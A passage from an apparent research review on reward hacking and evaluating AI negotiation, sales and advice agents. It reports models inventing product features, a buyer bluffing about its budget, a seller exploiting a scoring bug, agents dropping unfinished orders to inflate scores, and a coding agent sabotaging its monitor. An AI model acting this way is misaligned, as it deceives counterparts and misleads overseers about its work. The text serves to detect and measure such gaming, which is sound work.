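The survey is better evidence that people didn't notice a large difference than that there wasn't one. Its satisfaction estimate is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.7. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, with fair in the middle, so an average near 4 could come from deals that all seemed fair or from equal numbers of complaints in each direction. Asking "How fair was this deal to you?" would have avoided that problem.

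The experiment suggests that satisfaction can be an unreliable measure of the terms a negotiator reaches. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' study, in which shoppers were happy with bad purchases until they learned the facts. A developer who checked a negotiator only by asking its clients could miss a loss of a tenth of the price. The experiment isn't evidence of reward exploitation, because Opus and Haiku are different models and nobody trained either of them on these ratings.

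Price alone isn't enough either. One participant told Claude he wanted his coworkers to think him nice, not a haggler, so he might have been glad to take $3 less. Another came to collect a snowboard his agent had bought and found he already owned the same one. If the price was below his limit, a surplus calculation would count that purchase as a success. Interviews before the talks therefore need to cover more than prices, and clients should be able to say afterwards whether they still want what they got.

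### Sales pitches that invent details

An agent can also close more sales by misdescribing the goods. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for sales encourages this. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write two pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products, and told them to stay true to the product descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the two pitches. The researchers then trained each model to imitate the winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

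The paper's best-known result is a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different versions of the training.

| Llama's training | Wins against the untrained model | Relative rise in deceptive pitches |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating winning pitches | 56.3% | 5.7% |
| Imitation plus text feedback | 55.9% | 14.0% |

The "6.3%" means that the first model's win rate was 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The "14.0%" is the relative increase in the share of the second model's pitches that counted as deceptive. That share rose from a low starting point of 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024.

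To measure deception, El and Zou gave GPT-4o each product description and pitch along with a question based on US consumer protection law. They ran this judge three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54% of the pitches both before and after training. In the other run, the figure rose from 1.76% to 2.73%, which accounts for the whole increase in the average. A difference that depends on one run of the judge is too small to support a figure as precise as a 14% increase.

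The question was also poorly matched to the task. The judge had to decide whether the pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct. A pitch that invents a product feature is deceptive, but it doesn't recommend deception, so a judge that took the question literally would let it pass.

The researchers validated the judge against human labels on 20 pitches, half of them deceptive. The judge missed two of the deceptive pitches and raised no false alarms. But ten honest pitches are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, which matters here because nearly all the pitches in the experiment were honest. If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of about 1,000 honest pitches, it would produce about 20 false alarms, almost as many as the total number of pitches it flagged in the experiment.

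The direction of the result is more believable than its size. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, customers described by age, sex, education and income instead of short biographies. Deceptive pitches became more common in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. The clearest case was Llama trained with text feedback from the second audience, where the rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and was higher in all three runs of the judge.

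But the deception may not have sold the products. Qwen's rate of deceptive pitches rose by 57% with imitation alone and by 40% with text feedback, while its win rates stayed within about half a percentage point of 50%. To test this, the researchers would have to remove the false claims from winning pitches and see whether customers still chose those pitches.

The judge's results were steadier on a narrower question in another of their tasks, where models wrote social media posts about news articles. The judge checked whether a post contained any number that wasn't in the article. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's posts containing such numbers rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, and all three runs of the judge were within about 0.1 percentage points of those averages. But Llama's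 share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so competing for an audience does not always make a model less accurate.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 56.2% of 925 choices. This confirms that training made the pitches more persuasive, but participants saw only two pitches and couldn't tell which claims were true.

A better check would compare each claim with the product description. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of "soft and flexible silicone", which the description didn't mention. The judge could mark such a claim as unsupported, and a person could then look up whether the case was silicone. The lookup matters because an unsupported claim leaves a customer worse off only if it is false.

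### Training on a programmed payoff

When a designer sets both sides' limits, a program can also compute a reward from the terms of the deal. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model as a buyer this way. If a deal was possible, the buyer's reward for reaching one was its share of the surplus. Ending without a deal earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1 and ended the talks.

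Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. The seller began to refuse, and the deal rate fell until the buyer learned to make concessions. On new products, the buyer's share of the surplus in closed deals rose from 0.24 before training to 0.84 after, and its deal rate rose from 73% to 92%. The share of talks in which the buyer offered more than its budget fell from 10.4% to 0.1%.

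Much, but not all, of that skill carried over to a stronger seller. The buyer's average reward was 0.41 against GPT-5.4, compared with 0.77 against the kind of seller it had trained with. The 0.41 was still more than twice what GPT-5.4 earned as a buyer against the same seller.

A program computed the reward, so the buyer couldn't exploit a learned judge's preferences. But "a programmatic reward is still a proxy" (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026, *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*), and the buyer could exploit the program's rules or its opponent's habits.

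Seller models of four sizes were trained to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as price, delivery and warranty, against two GPT models acting as buyers. For the check, the sellers faced two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, in 1,152 negotiations. One small seller, trained with unusually large updates, improved its average score by 0.050. Its score rose by 0.112 against the GPT buyer, but its change of −0.012 against Claude was indistinguishable from zero.

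This seller had learned to hold out, and in talks that ended without a deal it repeated the same refusal to concede for all 12 of its turns. Its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 87.6%, but the deals it closed were better for it. Holding out seems to have worked better against GPT-family buyers than against Claude, although with only one buyer from each family, the difference could also come from something particular to either model. Averaging the results across both buyers would have hidden this difference.

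The same seller also often exploited a fault in the training program. If a seller accepted the buyer's offer and added new terms in the same message, the program counted those terms as agreed, even though the buyer had never seen them. The program ignored such additions during evaluation, but 56% of this seller's acceptances still contained them, compared with at most 5% for untrained sellers. A program that scores deals should count only terms that each side has proposed or accepted.

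Whether a trained agent will walk away from a bad deal depends on the payoff for reaching no deal, which the three projects set differently. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six settings, including a marketplace where it was the buyer.

| Project | Reward for no deal | Reward for going past the client's limit |
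|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | −1 |
| Hua and colleagues, marketplace | 0 | 0 |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | −0.3 | No limit in the payoff: every contract scores at least 0 |

Only the first payoff gives an agent a reason to prefer no deal to a harmful one. In the marketplace, overpaying doesn't lower the agent's payoff, and the sellers in the third project learned that even their worst possible contract was better than leaving. Those choices do no harm as long as a good deal is always available, as it was in the marketplace. A developer who plans to use such an agent elsewhere should first test it in negotiations where no good deal is possible.

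A payoff can also separate finishing a task from serving the client when it is used well. In a calendar setting from Hua and colleagues, the model could complete the task by scheduling a meeting at any time when both people were free. The reward was 1 for the client's favourite of those times and 0 for the one that suited the other person best. Training raised the model's average reward from 0.30 to 0.54, a difference that a count of scheduled meetings would not show.

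### Honesty

None of these payoffs includes a penalty for lying. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The buyer could have paid $26 more, so the statement was false. The reward made such statements more likely because they worked.

Many people accept bluffing about a price limit as part of bargaining but would object to a false claim about the goods, so a developer should count the two separately. Both are easy to check in a simulation because the evaluator knows the budget and the facts about the product. A language model can pick out each statement about the budget or the product, and a program can compare it with the record. The developer should also count both kinds of false statement for the untrained model, since agents invent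 things without being rewarded for it. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home.

A count of false statements doesn't show how much they mattered. An evaluator could measure a lie's effect by replaying the negotiation many times from the point just before the lie and telling the counterpart the truth. If the original price was $30 and the replays average $38, the lie saved the buyer about $8.

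In real negotiations, the evaluator won't have a complete record. The evaluator can still check claims about goods against the goods themselves, but can check a claim about the client's limit only if the client stated that limit beforehand.

### The other side's interests

A negotiator can score better by taking more of the surplus or by finding terms that suit both sides. When price is the only term, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, but both sides can gain when they negotiate several terms. For example, a seller who cares mostly about price can offer fast delivery to a buyer who needs it, in exchange for a higher price.

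Tabacof and Joglekar measured this by also calculating the buyer's payoff. Their two largest sellers, trained with different update sizes, finished with almost the same score, 0.620 and 0.623. Each had gained about 0.08 over the untrained model. With the first seller, the buyer's payoff fell by 0.072 and the total for both sides hardly changed. With the second, the buyer's payoff fell by 0.039 and the total rose by 0.042. The second seller was much better for buyers, but the reward did not reflect this.

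Hua and colleagues built fairness into the reward for three of their settings. When two agents divide a set of items, for instance, the program finds the divisions in which neither side would prefer the other's share and no change could help one side without hurting the other. The agent's best result among these is its reference point, and the reward rises fastest around it. The reference point adjusts for how hard a negotiation is but does little to protect the other side, because the reward keeps rising beyond it. With a reference point of 0.6, raising the agent's result from 0.8 to the maximum of 1 would still add 0.18 to its reward.

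Whether a loss for the other side counts as exploitation depends on what the designer wanted. Someone who hires an agent to sell a house usually wants a high price, even at the buyer's expense. A hospital negotiating shifts with its nurses probably wants something else. In either case, an evaluator can search the possible contracts for one that would have been better for both sides. If such contracts become more common during training, the agent is missing gains that both sides could have had. When the other side is a real person with unknown preferences, the evaluator can ask them to compare the agreed contract with a few alternatives that the client likes equally well.

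### Whether the deal is kept

All of these simulations end when somebody accepts an offer. In practice, a buyer may cancel, pay late or return the goods, particularly after discovering that the seller misled them. A payoff calculated at acceptance gives the agent full credit even if the buyer later cancels.

Suppose a seller's floor is 80. One agent sells at 95, but only 60% of its deals go through. Another sells at 90, and 95% of its deals go through. If a broken deal costs nothing, their average gains are

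0.60 × 15 = 9 and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

The first agent looks 50% better on the day of the deal and slightly worse a month later. Broken deals usually cost something, which would widen that later gap.

A developer can check this by randomly assigning customers to an earlier or later checkpoint, then tracking deliveries, payments, cancellations and disputes for a fixed period. In a simulation, the developer can tell the counterpart the full facts after it accepts and let it withdraw. The counterpart should decide by a fixed rule, such as whether the contract still beats its outside option, because a simulated person who dislikes conflict might keep a deal that a real person would cancel.

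### Future dealings

A hard bargain can also cost the client later business. Suppose that after every deal a customer returns with probability p and the client gains s each time. The expected total gain from that customer is

s / (1 − p).

An agent that gains 15 per deal but keeps only half its customers after each one will earn 30 in total, while an agent that gains 10 and keeps 80% will earn 50. Training on the payoff from each deal alone would favor the first agent.

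Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this with a version of their test that links several deals into one session. The agent carries over its cash and its beliefs about each supplier, and goes bankrupt if the cash runs out. The five strongest models survived every session and ended with $380 to $443, while GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. This shows how small mistakes add up, but the ledger tracks only the agent's money, not whether a supplier would want to deal with that agent again.

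A fuller simulation would give the counterparts memories and a choice of partners, and let them warn each other about agents that had cheated them. A developer could again assign real customers at random to different checkpoints and compare how many return over the next few months, and on what terms. But return rates have the same weakness as satisfaction ratings. The seller whose agent got $38 for a bike that could have sold for $65 may happily use the same agent again, so the developer should also calculate what each returning customer gained.

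## Telling exploitation from honest failure

A high proxy reward with a poor result on an independent check can have an innocent cause. A sales agent whose customers keep cancelling may have misled them, or it may have misunderstood what they needed. The check may also be faulty, which a developer can investigate by running it on work known to be good, such as the reference programs in *SpecBench*. Ordinary mistakes are harder to rule out, because they can produce the same scores as exploitation.

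### Three episodes with the same gap

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to distinguish exploitation from honest failure. An agent receives a list of orders and a set of delivery records. For each order, it must record how much arrived and cite the supporting deliveries. The agent's score is the share of orders in its report that it has marked complete. The score is deliberately exploitable, because the agent can remove orders from the report or mark an order complete without doing the work. A separate program, hidden from the agent, calculates true progress as the share of required orders with a correct entry.

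The table describes three scripted episodes, each with six required orders.

| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Gap | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered all six orders using real evidence, but got two quantities wrong and omitted evidence from another entry; marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Entered three orders correctly, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
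| Entered three orders correctly and removed the other three from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column comes from a counterfactual test, which works out what the score would have been without the suspected manipulation. A program replays the agent's recorded actions, looks for either kind of manipulation, undoes its effect on the final report, and recalculates the score. In the second episode, it clears the three unsupported completion marks, which leaves three of the six orders complete. In the third, it restores the missing orders, which changes the score from three out of three to three out of six.

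There is nothing to undo in the first episode, because the agent entered real evidence for every order before marking it complete. Its score stays at 1.0 even though half the entries are wrong. The score is too high because it doesn't account for errors in the entries, and the agent did nothing to change what the score counted.

The test also separates attempted manipulations from successful ones. Kezendirane counts a manipulation as successful only if the original score is higher than the repaired one. If an agent removes an unfinished order and later puts it back, for example, the repair leaves the score unchanged, so the manipulation doesn't count as successful.

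Model judges were less reliable than the replay. In 60 unscripted episodes with a small agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 9 of 14 exploitation attempts and 1 of 35 honest failures. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 4 attempts and no honest failures with one prompt, and 13 attempts and 20 honest failures with another. Because there were only 14 attempts, Gemini's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 84%.

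Counterfactual repair works only if the evaluator correctly identifies what to undo. Suppose an agent has finished two of four required orders, for a score of 0.50. If it adds and completes two orders from outside the task, its score rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes of this kind. A simple program that had caught all 14 attempts at the two known manipulations missed all 25. Gemini also missed them all, although its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders. Llama 3.1 8B, when given the full log of actions, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures, but its explanations all wrongly stated that the agent had removed required orders. A developer who acted on them would have repaired the wrong part of the score.

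### Failures that nobody planned

Kezendirane cites *SpecBench* as finding that most of the gap between visible and hidden tests came from failures that were not deliberate. The paper supports this, although Zhao and colleagues classified the programs by what had gone wrong and did not calculate how much of the gap each cause produced. Deliberate exploits such as the lookup-table compiler were rare. Much more often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. In the database that failed most of its hidden tests, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table.

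Weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly all models scored about equally well on the visible tests. The weaker models also produced more programs with features that did not work together. A lack of skill explains this pattern more easily than a greater tendency to cheat.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had used a different set of tests and not optimised it for *SpecBench*. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The tests used in development contained only valid programs, so they never exposed the problem.

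Zhao and colleagues count this gap as reward hacking because the compiler had been fitted to an incomplete set of tests. But the gap is better evidence of missing tests than of exploitation, because the compiler handled valid programs well and earned its high score on the original tests by doing most of the task.

Adding visible tests can help find the cause of a gap, but the results are hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 to 9 percentage points, so the agents could apparently do the work once they had feedback on it. However, the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. A gap that remains after better feedback does not prove that an agent is cheating, because the task may be too hard.

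### Changing the surface of a text

If a report left out some orders, a program can put them back and recalculate the score exactly. An evaluator can't do this with a piece of advice, but can rewrite it without the feature that may have raised its score and score it again. If bullet points raised an answer's score, the score should fall when the same content is written in paragraphs.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an output with a different format, for example by removing headings or turning paragraphs into bullet points. It makes five more by paraphrasing the text or extracting its key information while keeping the format. If J is the judge's score, the two effects are

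F = J(original) − average J(reformatted versions)

C = J(original) − average J(versions with changed content).

The test flags an output when F / (F + C) is above 0.6, meaning that format accounts for more than 60% of the combined effect. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.)

In one pair of examples, the judge scored a repetitive summary full of bullet points 8.2 out of 10 and a clear, concise one 8.1, while people scored them 5.1 and 7.9. The repetitive summary had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, a ratio of 1.63, so the test flags it. The clear summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, a ratio of 0.35.

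Akter and colleagues intended the ratio to stay between 0 and 1, but a negative content effect can push it outside that range. With F = 0.10 and C = −0.15, the ratio is −2 and the test does not flag the result, even though only the format helped the score. Evaluators should therefore also check the two effects separately.

The rewrites also have to keep the meaning. Akter and colleagues used one language model to measure how similar each rewrite was to the original and another to check that each text implied the other. About 94% of the reformatted versions passed, and people agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of a sample.

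They applied the same requirement to the content versions, which is a weakness in the design. A good judge should score a faithful paraphrase about the same as the original, so C can be small even when an answer fully deserves its marks. Removing something important would better test whether the judge responds to content. Fan and Yoon did this with medical answers by deleting the passages that had earned a credit.

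### How often the stress test is right

Akter and colleagues trained language models to summarise, follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and write long answers with citations. Three people labelled each of 1,200 pairs of responses, and about 17% of the cases involved gaming the judge.

The paper's headline figures are for summaries with GPT-4 as the judge. Precision was 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that were gaming), and recall was 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that were flagged). Across all four tasks, precision was 71.7% and recall was 75.2%. At these overall rates, the detector would find about 154 of the 205 gaming cases among 1,200 cases and raise about 61 false alarms.

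Even these results came from the full detector, which combines the stress test with tracking whether the judge's scores still agree with people's and looking for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Without the stress test, precision was 68.1% and recall 70.8%, each about four percentage points lower.

The stress test misses most faults that don't depend on format. By itself, it found 76% of the gaming that depended on format, but only 14% of confident false statements, 12% of flattering agreement and 18% of invented citations. A judge that accepts an invented court case in a bullet point will probably also accept it in a paragraph, so a stable score under reformatting is no evidence that an answer is true. The comparison with people's scores caught 67–71% of these three kinds of fault, but it requires human ratings.

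A policy can also learn to evade the stress test. When Akter and colleagues trained models to game the judge while evading the test, the test's precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%.

### Testing a padded piece of advice

The reformatted versions stay within 5% of the original length, so they cannot reveal padding. An evaluator needs a separate rewrite for that.

Suppose someone owes money on a credit card at 22% interest and asks what to do with a spare $300 a month. The policy's answer recommends putting the $300 towards the card and keeping $500 aside for emergencies, surrounded by remarks about how overwhelming money can feel and how everybody's circumstances are different. The evaluator writes three more versions of the answer and has the training judge score them all (the scores are invented).

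| Version | Words | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 8.6 |
| Shortened, with the same advice | 40 | 6.8 |
| Shortened version made long again, with no new advice | 190 | 8.4 |
| Original with the advice about the card replaced by more general remarks | 190 | 8.1 |

Shortening the answer lowers its score by 1.8 points, but length may not explain the whole drop, because a language model often changes other things when it rewrites a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this by asking GPT-4o to change whether a film review began with a vowel, which should not affect its quality. The reward for one review full of typing errors rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the errors. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the errors stayed corrected and the reward remained at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites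 therefore correctly showed that the first letter had no effect.

For the financial advice, the equivalent comparison is between the shortened version and the one made long again, which gives a length effect of 8.4 − 6.8 = 1.6 points. The other 0.2 points probably come from incidental changes. This correction works if the rewriter makes similar incidental changes when lengthening a text as when shortening one, and if those changes affect the score equally in long and short texts.

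Removing the main recommendation lowers the judge's score by only 0.5 points, so padding affects the score about three times as much as the advice does. Using the same ratio as the stress test, length accounts for 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.5), or 76%, of the combined effect.

The evaluator still has to find out whether the padding deserves those points. A longer answer may be better if it explains why paying off the card comes first. The judge may also be too harsh on short answers. If the 40-word version deserves 8.5, the original's 8.6 is about right and the 6.8 is too low. Akter and colleagues offer a proof that a large format effect means the judge has overrated the original, but it holds only if the judge has not underrated the reformatted version.

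People's preferences can help distinguish exploitation from honest failure. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each change, they compared models' choices with those of three people on 100 pairs of answers. Overall, the models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about lists, because people often preferred lists too. A judge that lowers an answer's score when a list becomes a paragraph may therefore be right.

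For the credit-card advice, the evaluator could ask a financial adviser to grade the long and short versions without seeing the judge's scores. If the adviser rates the short version at least as highly, padding has inflated the judge's score for the long one. The evaluator would then know that the judge overrates padding, but would need to repeat the test on earlier checkpoints to find out whether training had made the policy pad its answers more.

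### The question of intent

Counterfactual repair can show that a particular action inflated a score, and rewriting, together with a separate judgement of quality, can show that a particular feature inflated it. Neither method shows whether the system intended to cheat. An agent that removes unfinished orders from its report may be hiding them, or it may have wrongly concluded that a report should list only finished work, and Kezendirane's test gives both cases the same label.

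Exploitation does not require intent. The Reddit summariser could write "pls halp" simply because training had made high-scoring phrases more likely. A developer repairing the reward mainly needs to know which phrase or action it scores too highly. Intent matters more when deciding whether to trust the system with other work. Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that?* gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the software meant to monitor it. The agent may be scheming or may have made a mistake, and these need very different fixes.

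In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of intent in text-based games. They hid solutions in files the agent could open and planted bugs in the games' code, so a program could record every use of these shortcuts. In some cases, a model acknowledged the rules in its written reasoning before breaking them. Models that had used a shortcut once almost always used it again in later games.

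Roth and colleagues take this repetition as a sign of deliberate exploitation, but a model that mistook the solution file for a legitimate part of the game would also keep opening it. The instructions in their main comparison of models did not say whether agents could read other files. A separate experiment that explicitly prohibited hacking is more informative, because shortcuts became less common but did not disappear, and unclear rules cannot explain the remaining cases. Accidents might still explain them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by mistake.

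*Model Incrimination* makes this kind of experiment the second step of a general procedure. Investigators first look for possible explanations in the model's reasoning, then change the environment to test them. In the order task, for example, they could add an instruction that unfinished orders must stay in the report. An agent that had misunderstood the report's purpose should then stop removing them.

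Nobody can observe a model's motives directly, so the procedure relies on several independent experiments supporting the same explanation. The researchers used six test environments and concluded that reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. They attributed Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts to a preference for less effort. They found no good evidence that it believed it was going against the user's wishes, but they could not rule that out because of confounding factors in their experiments.

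## Building and calibrating a check for a new task

Most of the checks so far relied on facts that researchers already had, such as a product table, a set of hidden tests or a counterpart's price limit. For a new task, a developer has to gather that evidence, ideally before training starts. Suppose a developer wants to train an assistant that advises tenants in disputes with their landlords. Its reward will combine tenants' ratings with a language model's marks against a rubric. (The example and its figures are invented.)

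### State what success means for the tenant

The definition of success should describe what happens to the tenant rather than the text, because a clear, helpful-sounding answer can still lead a tenant to lose their home. For this assistant, an answer succeeds if a tenant who follows it takes a step the law allows, takes it in time, and does not end up worse off than if they had done nothing.

A landlord has kept a tenant's $1,400 deposit because of a stained carpet. Local rules give her 30 days from moving out to demand it back in writing, and 19 days have passed. A good answer tells her to send the demand within 11 days and to ask for proof of the damage. Another tenant wants to stop paying rent until his landlord repairs the heating. If that would let the landlord evict him, an answer that encourages it fails, even if it is sympathetic.

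The definition also has to cover tenants who are in the wrong, or an assistant that sides with every tenant could pass. If the first tenant admits that she ruined the carpet, success might mean that she learns she will probably lose and offers to pay part of the cost. The developer should also decide what duties the assistant has to the landlord. In this example, it may argue for the tenant but may not help her fake evidence.

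### List ways to raise the reward without success

The developer then writes down how an answer could score well and still fail the tenant. Tenants may give high ratings to an assistant that tells them they are right. The rubric judge may credit a confident reference to a law that does not exist. If the rubric mostly rewards answers for including things, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics did, an answer that lists every possible remedy will score well but make the deadline hard to find.

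A language model can extend this list by attacking the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write bad answers that earned full marks, a second confirm that each answer had a serious fault, and a third revise the rubric to catch the fault. They repeated this cycle up to seven times. One rubric checked only that an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so before the revision, an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

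The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacking model did not write out its bad answers, the figure was 71.7%. The developer of the tenant assistant should therefore write complete bad answers, including the fake law and the buried deadline. The developer should also keep some of them out of the rubric's revision, to test later whether the independent check catches them.

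### Choose evidence the assistant cannot shape

Housing lawyers can write a case key for each dispute before the assistant answers it. The key records the deadline, the steps open to the tenant, the steps that would hurt the tenant, and any missing fact that would change the advice. A grader then compares the answer with the key instead of deciding whether it sounds right.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its verdicts. Its pass rate under its own judging rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. In a test of the judge, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers even when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, with the other answer still in view.

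A judge that works out the answer independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its error rate. This works well in school mathematics, where the judge was usually right. It would work less well in housing law, where a model may be wrong about a local deadline, so the lawyers should supply the answer. Zhou also kept the policy's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. When the policy could reason and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about nine points.

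The check also needs disputes that the assistant has not trained on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that new inputs and new evaluators solve different problems. New disputes can reveal that the assistant has memorised its training cases, while a different judge can reveal that it has learned the training judge's quirks.

### Fix the pass rule in advance

The lawyers answer four yes-or-no questions about each answer:

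- Does it give the right deadline?
- Does it recommend at least one step that is open to the tenant?
- Does it avoid every step that would hurt the tenant?
- Is it free of false statements that could change what the tenant does?

An answer passes only if all four replies are yes, so a good list of options cannot make up for a missed deadline. An answer that only tells the tenant to see a lawyer fails the first question.

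The rule for combining criteria into a score can determine whether performance appears to improve. Suppose that before training, half the answers meet all four criteria and half meet only one. After training, 30% meet all four and 70% meet three. The average rises from 2.5 to 3.3 criteria, while the share of answers meeting all four falls from 50% to 30%. A developer who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either an improvement or a decline.

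The developer should therefore try the questions on about 50 answers from the untrained model, clarify any wording that the lawyers interpret differently, and then finalize the rule. The plan should also specify what will trigger an investigation, such as a ten-point fall in true success while the reward rises.

### Measure the judge against experts

Lawyers cannot read every answer, so a language model applies the four questions to most of them. To find out how often it errs, the lawyers label a calibration sample that the model also judges. Two numbers describe the model's errors:

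- Sensitivity is the share of truly successful answers that the judge passes.
- Specificity is the share of truly failed answers that the judge fails, or one minus the false positive rate.

The earlier formula for a pass/fail judge, f + (s − f)Q, gives the observed pass rate, with s as the sensitivity and f as one minus the specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves it for Q, the true success rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

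true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge's sensitivity stays at 0.90 throughout training, but its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 because the assistant's bad answers become more persuasive.

| | Before training | After training | After training, using the old specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed pass rate | 50% | 62% | 62% |
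| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Estimated true success | 43% | 44% | 60% |

True success has barely changed, but the raw pass rate has risen by 12 points. Correcting it with the old specificity increases the apparent gain to 17 points, so an outdated correction can make the estimate less accurate than no correction.

Specificity has fallen even further in real experiments. Zhou saw it drop from 0.35 to 0.09. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on mathematics problems in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start and between 47% and 99% late in training. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. The smaller model did not clearly improve even when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so the judges may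 not be the cause of its flat accuracy. The larger model gained about five points with that reward.

Researchers often assume that a judge's error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's sensitivity (0.871) and specificity (0.968) on 164 labelled pairs of items from scientific reviews, then applied these figures to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists this assumption among its limitations. The assumption is more reasonable there than in training, because nobody was optimising the reviews against GPT-5.4.

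Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction because it still works when the proportion of good answers changes, provided the judge's error rate on good answers and its error rate on bad answers both stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the correction can otherwise make a comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The developer of the tenant assistant should therefore label a new sample at each checkpoint that matters.

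### Combine many model verdicts with a few expert labels

The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. After training, this divisor is 0.5 for the tenant judge, so chance errors double. By Lee and colleagues' formula, 200 randomly chosen expert labels and 1,000 further verdicts from the judge give an estimate of 44%, plus or minus about 13 points. Averaging the 200 expert labels alone, without the judge, would give a margin of about seven points.

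A method called PPI++ makes better use of both. It starts from the experts' average and adjusts it according to the judge:

estimate = expert pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the expert sample).

Suppose the lawyers pass 46% of their 200 answers. The judge passes 65% of the same answers but 62% of the other 1,000, which suggests the lawyers' sample was slightly better than average. With λ = 0.4, the estimated pass rate is 0.46 + 0.4 × (0.62 − 0.65), or about 45%.

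The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so λ is near zero when the judge is poor. For the tenant assistant after training, the 1,000 verdicts shrink the margin of error from about seven points to six, about as much as 55 extra expert labels would. Before training, when the judge was better, they would have helped as much as about 130 extra labels.

Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a sensitivity and specificity that added up to 1.09. Fiedler recommends reporting both numbers and making weaker claims when their sum is close to 1.

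### Choose judges with different errors

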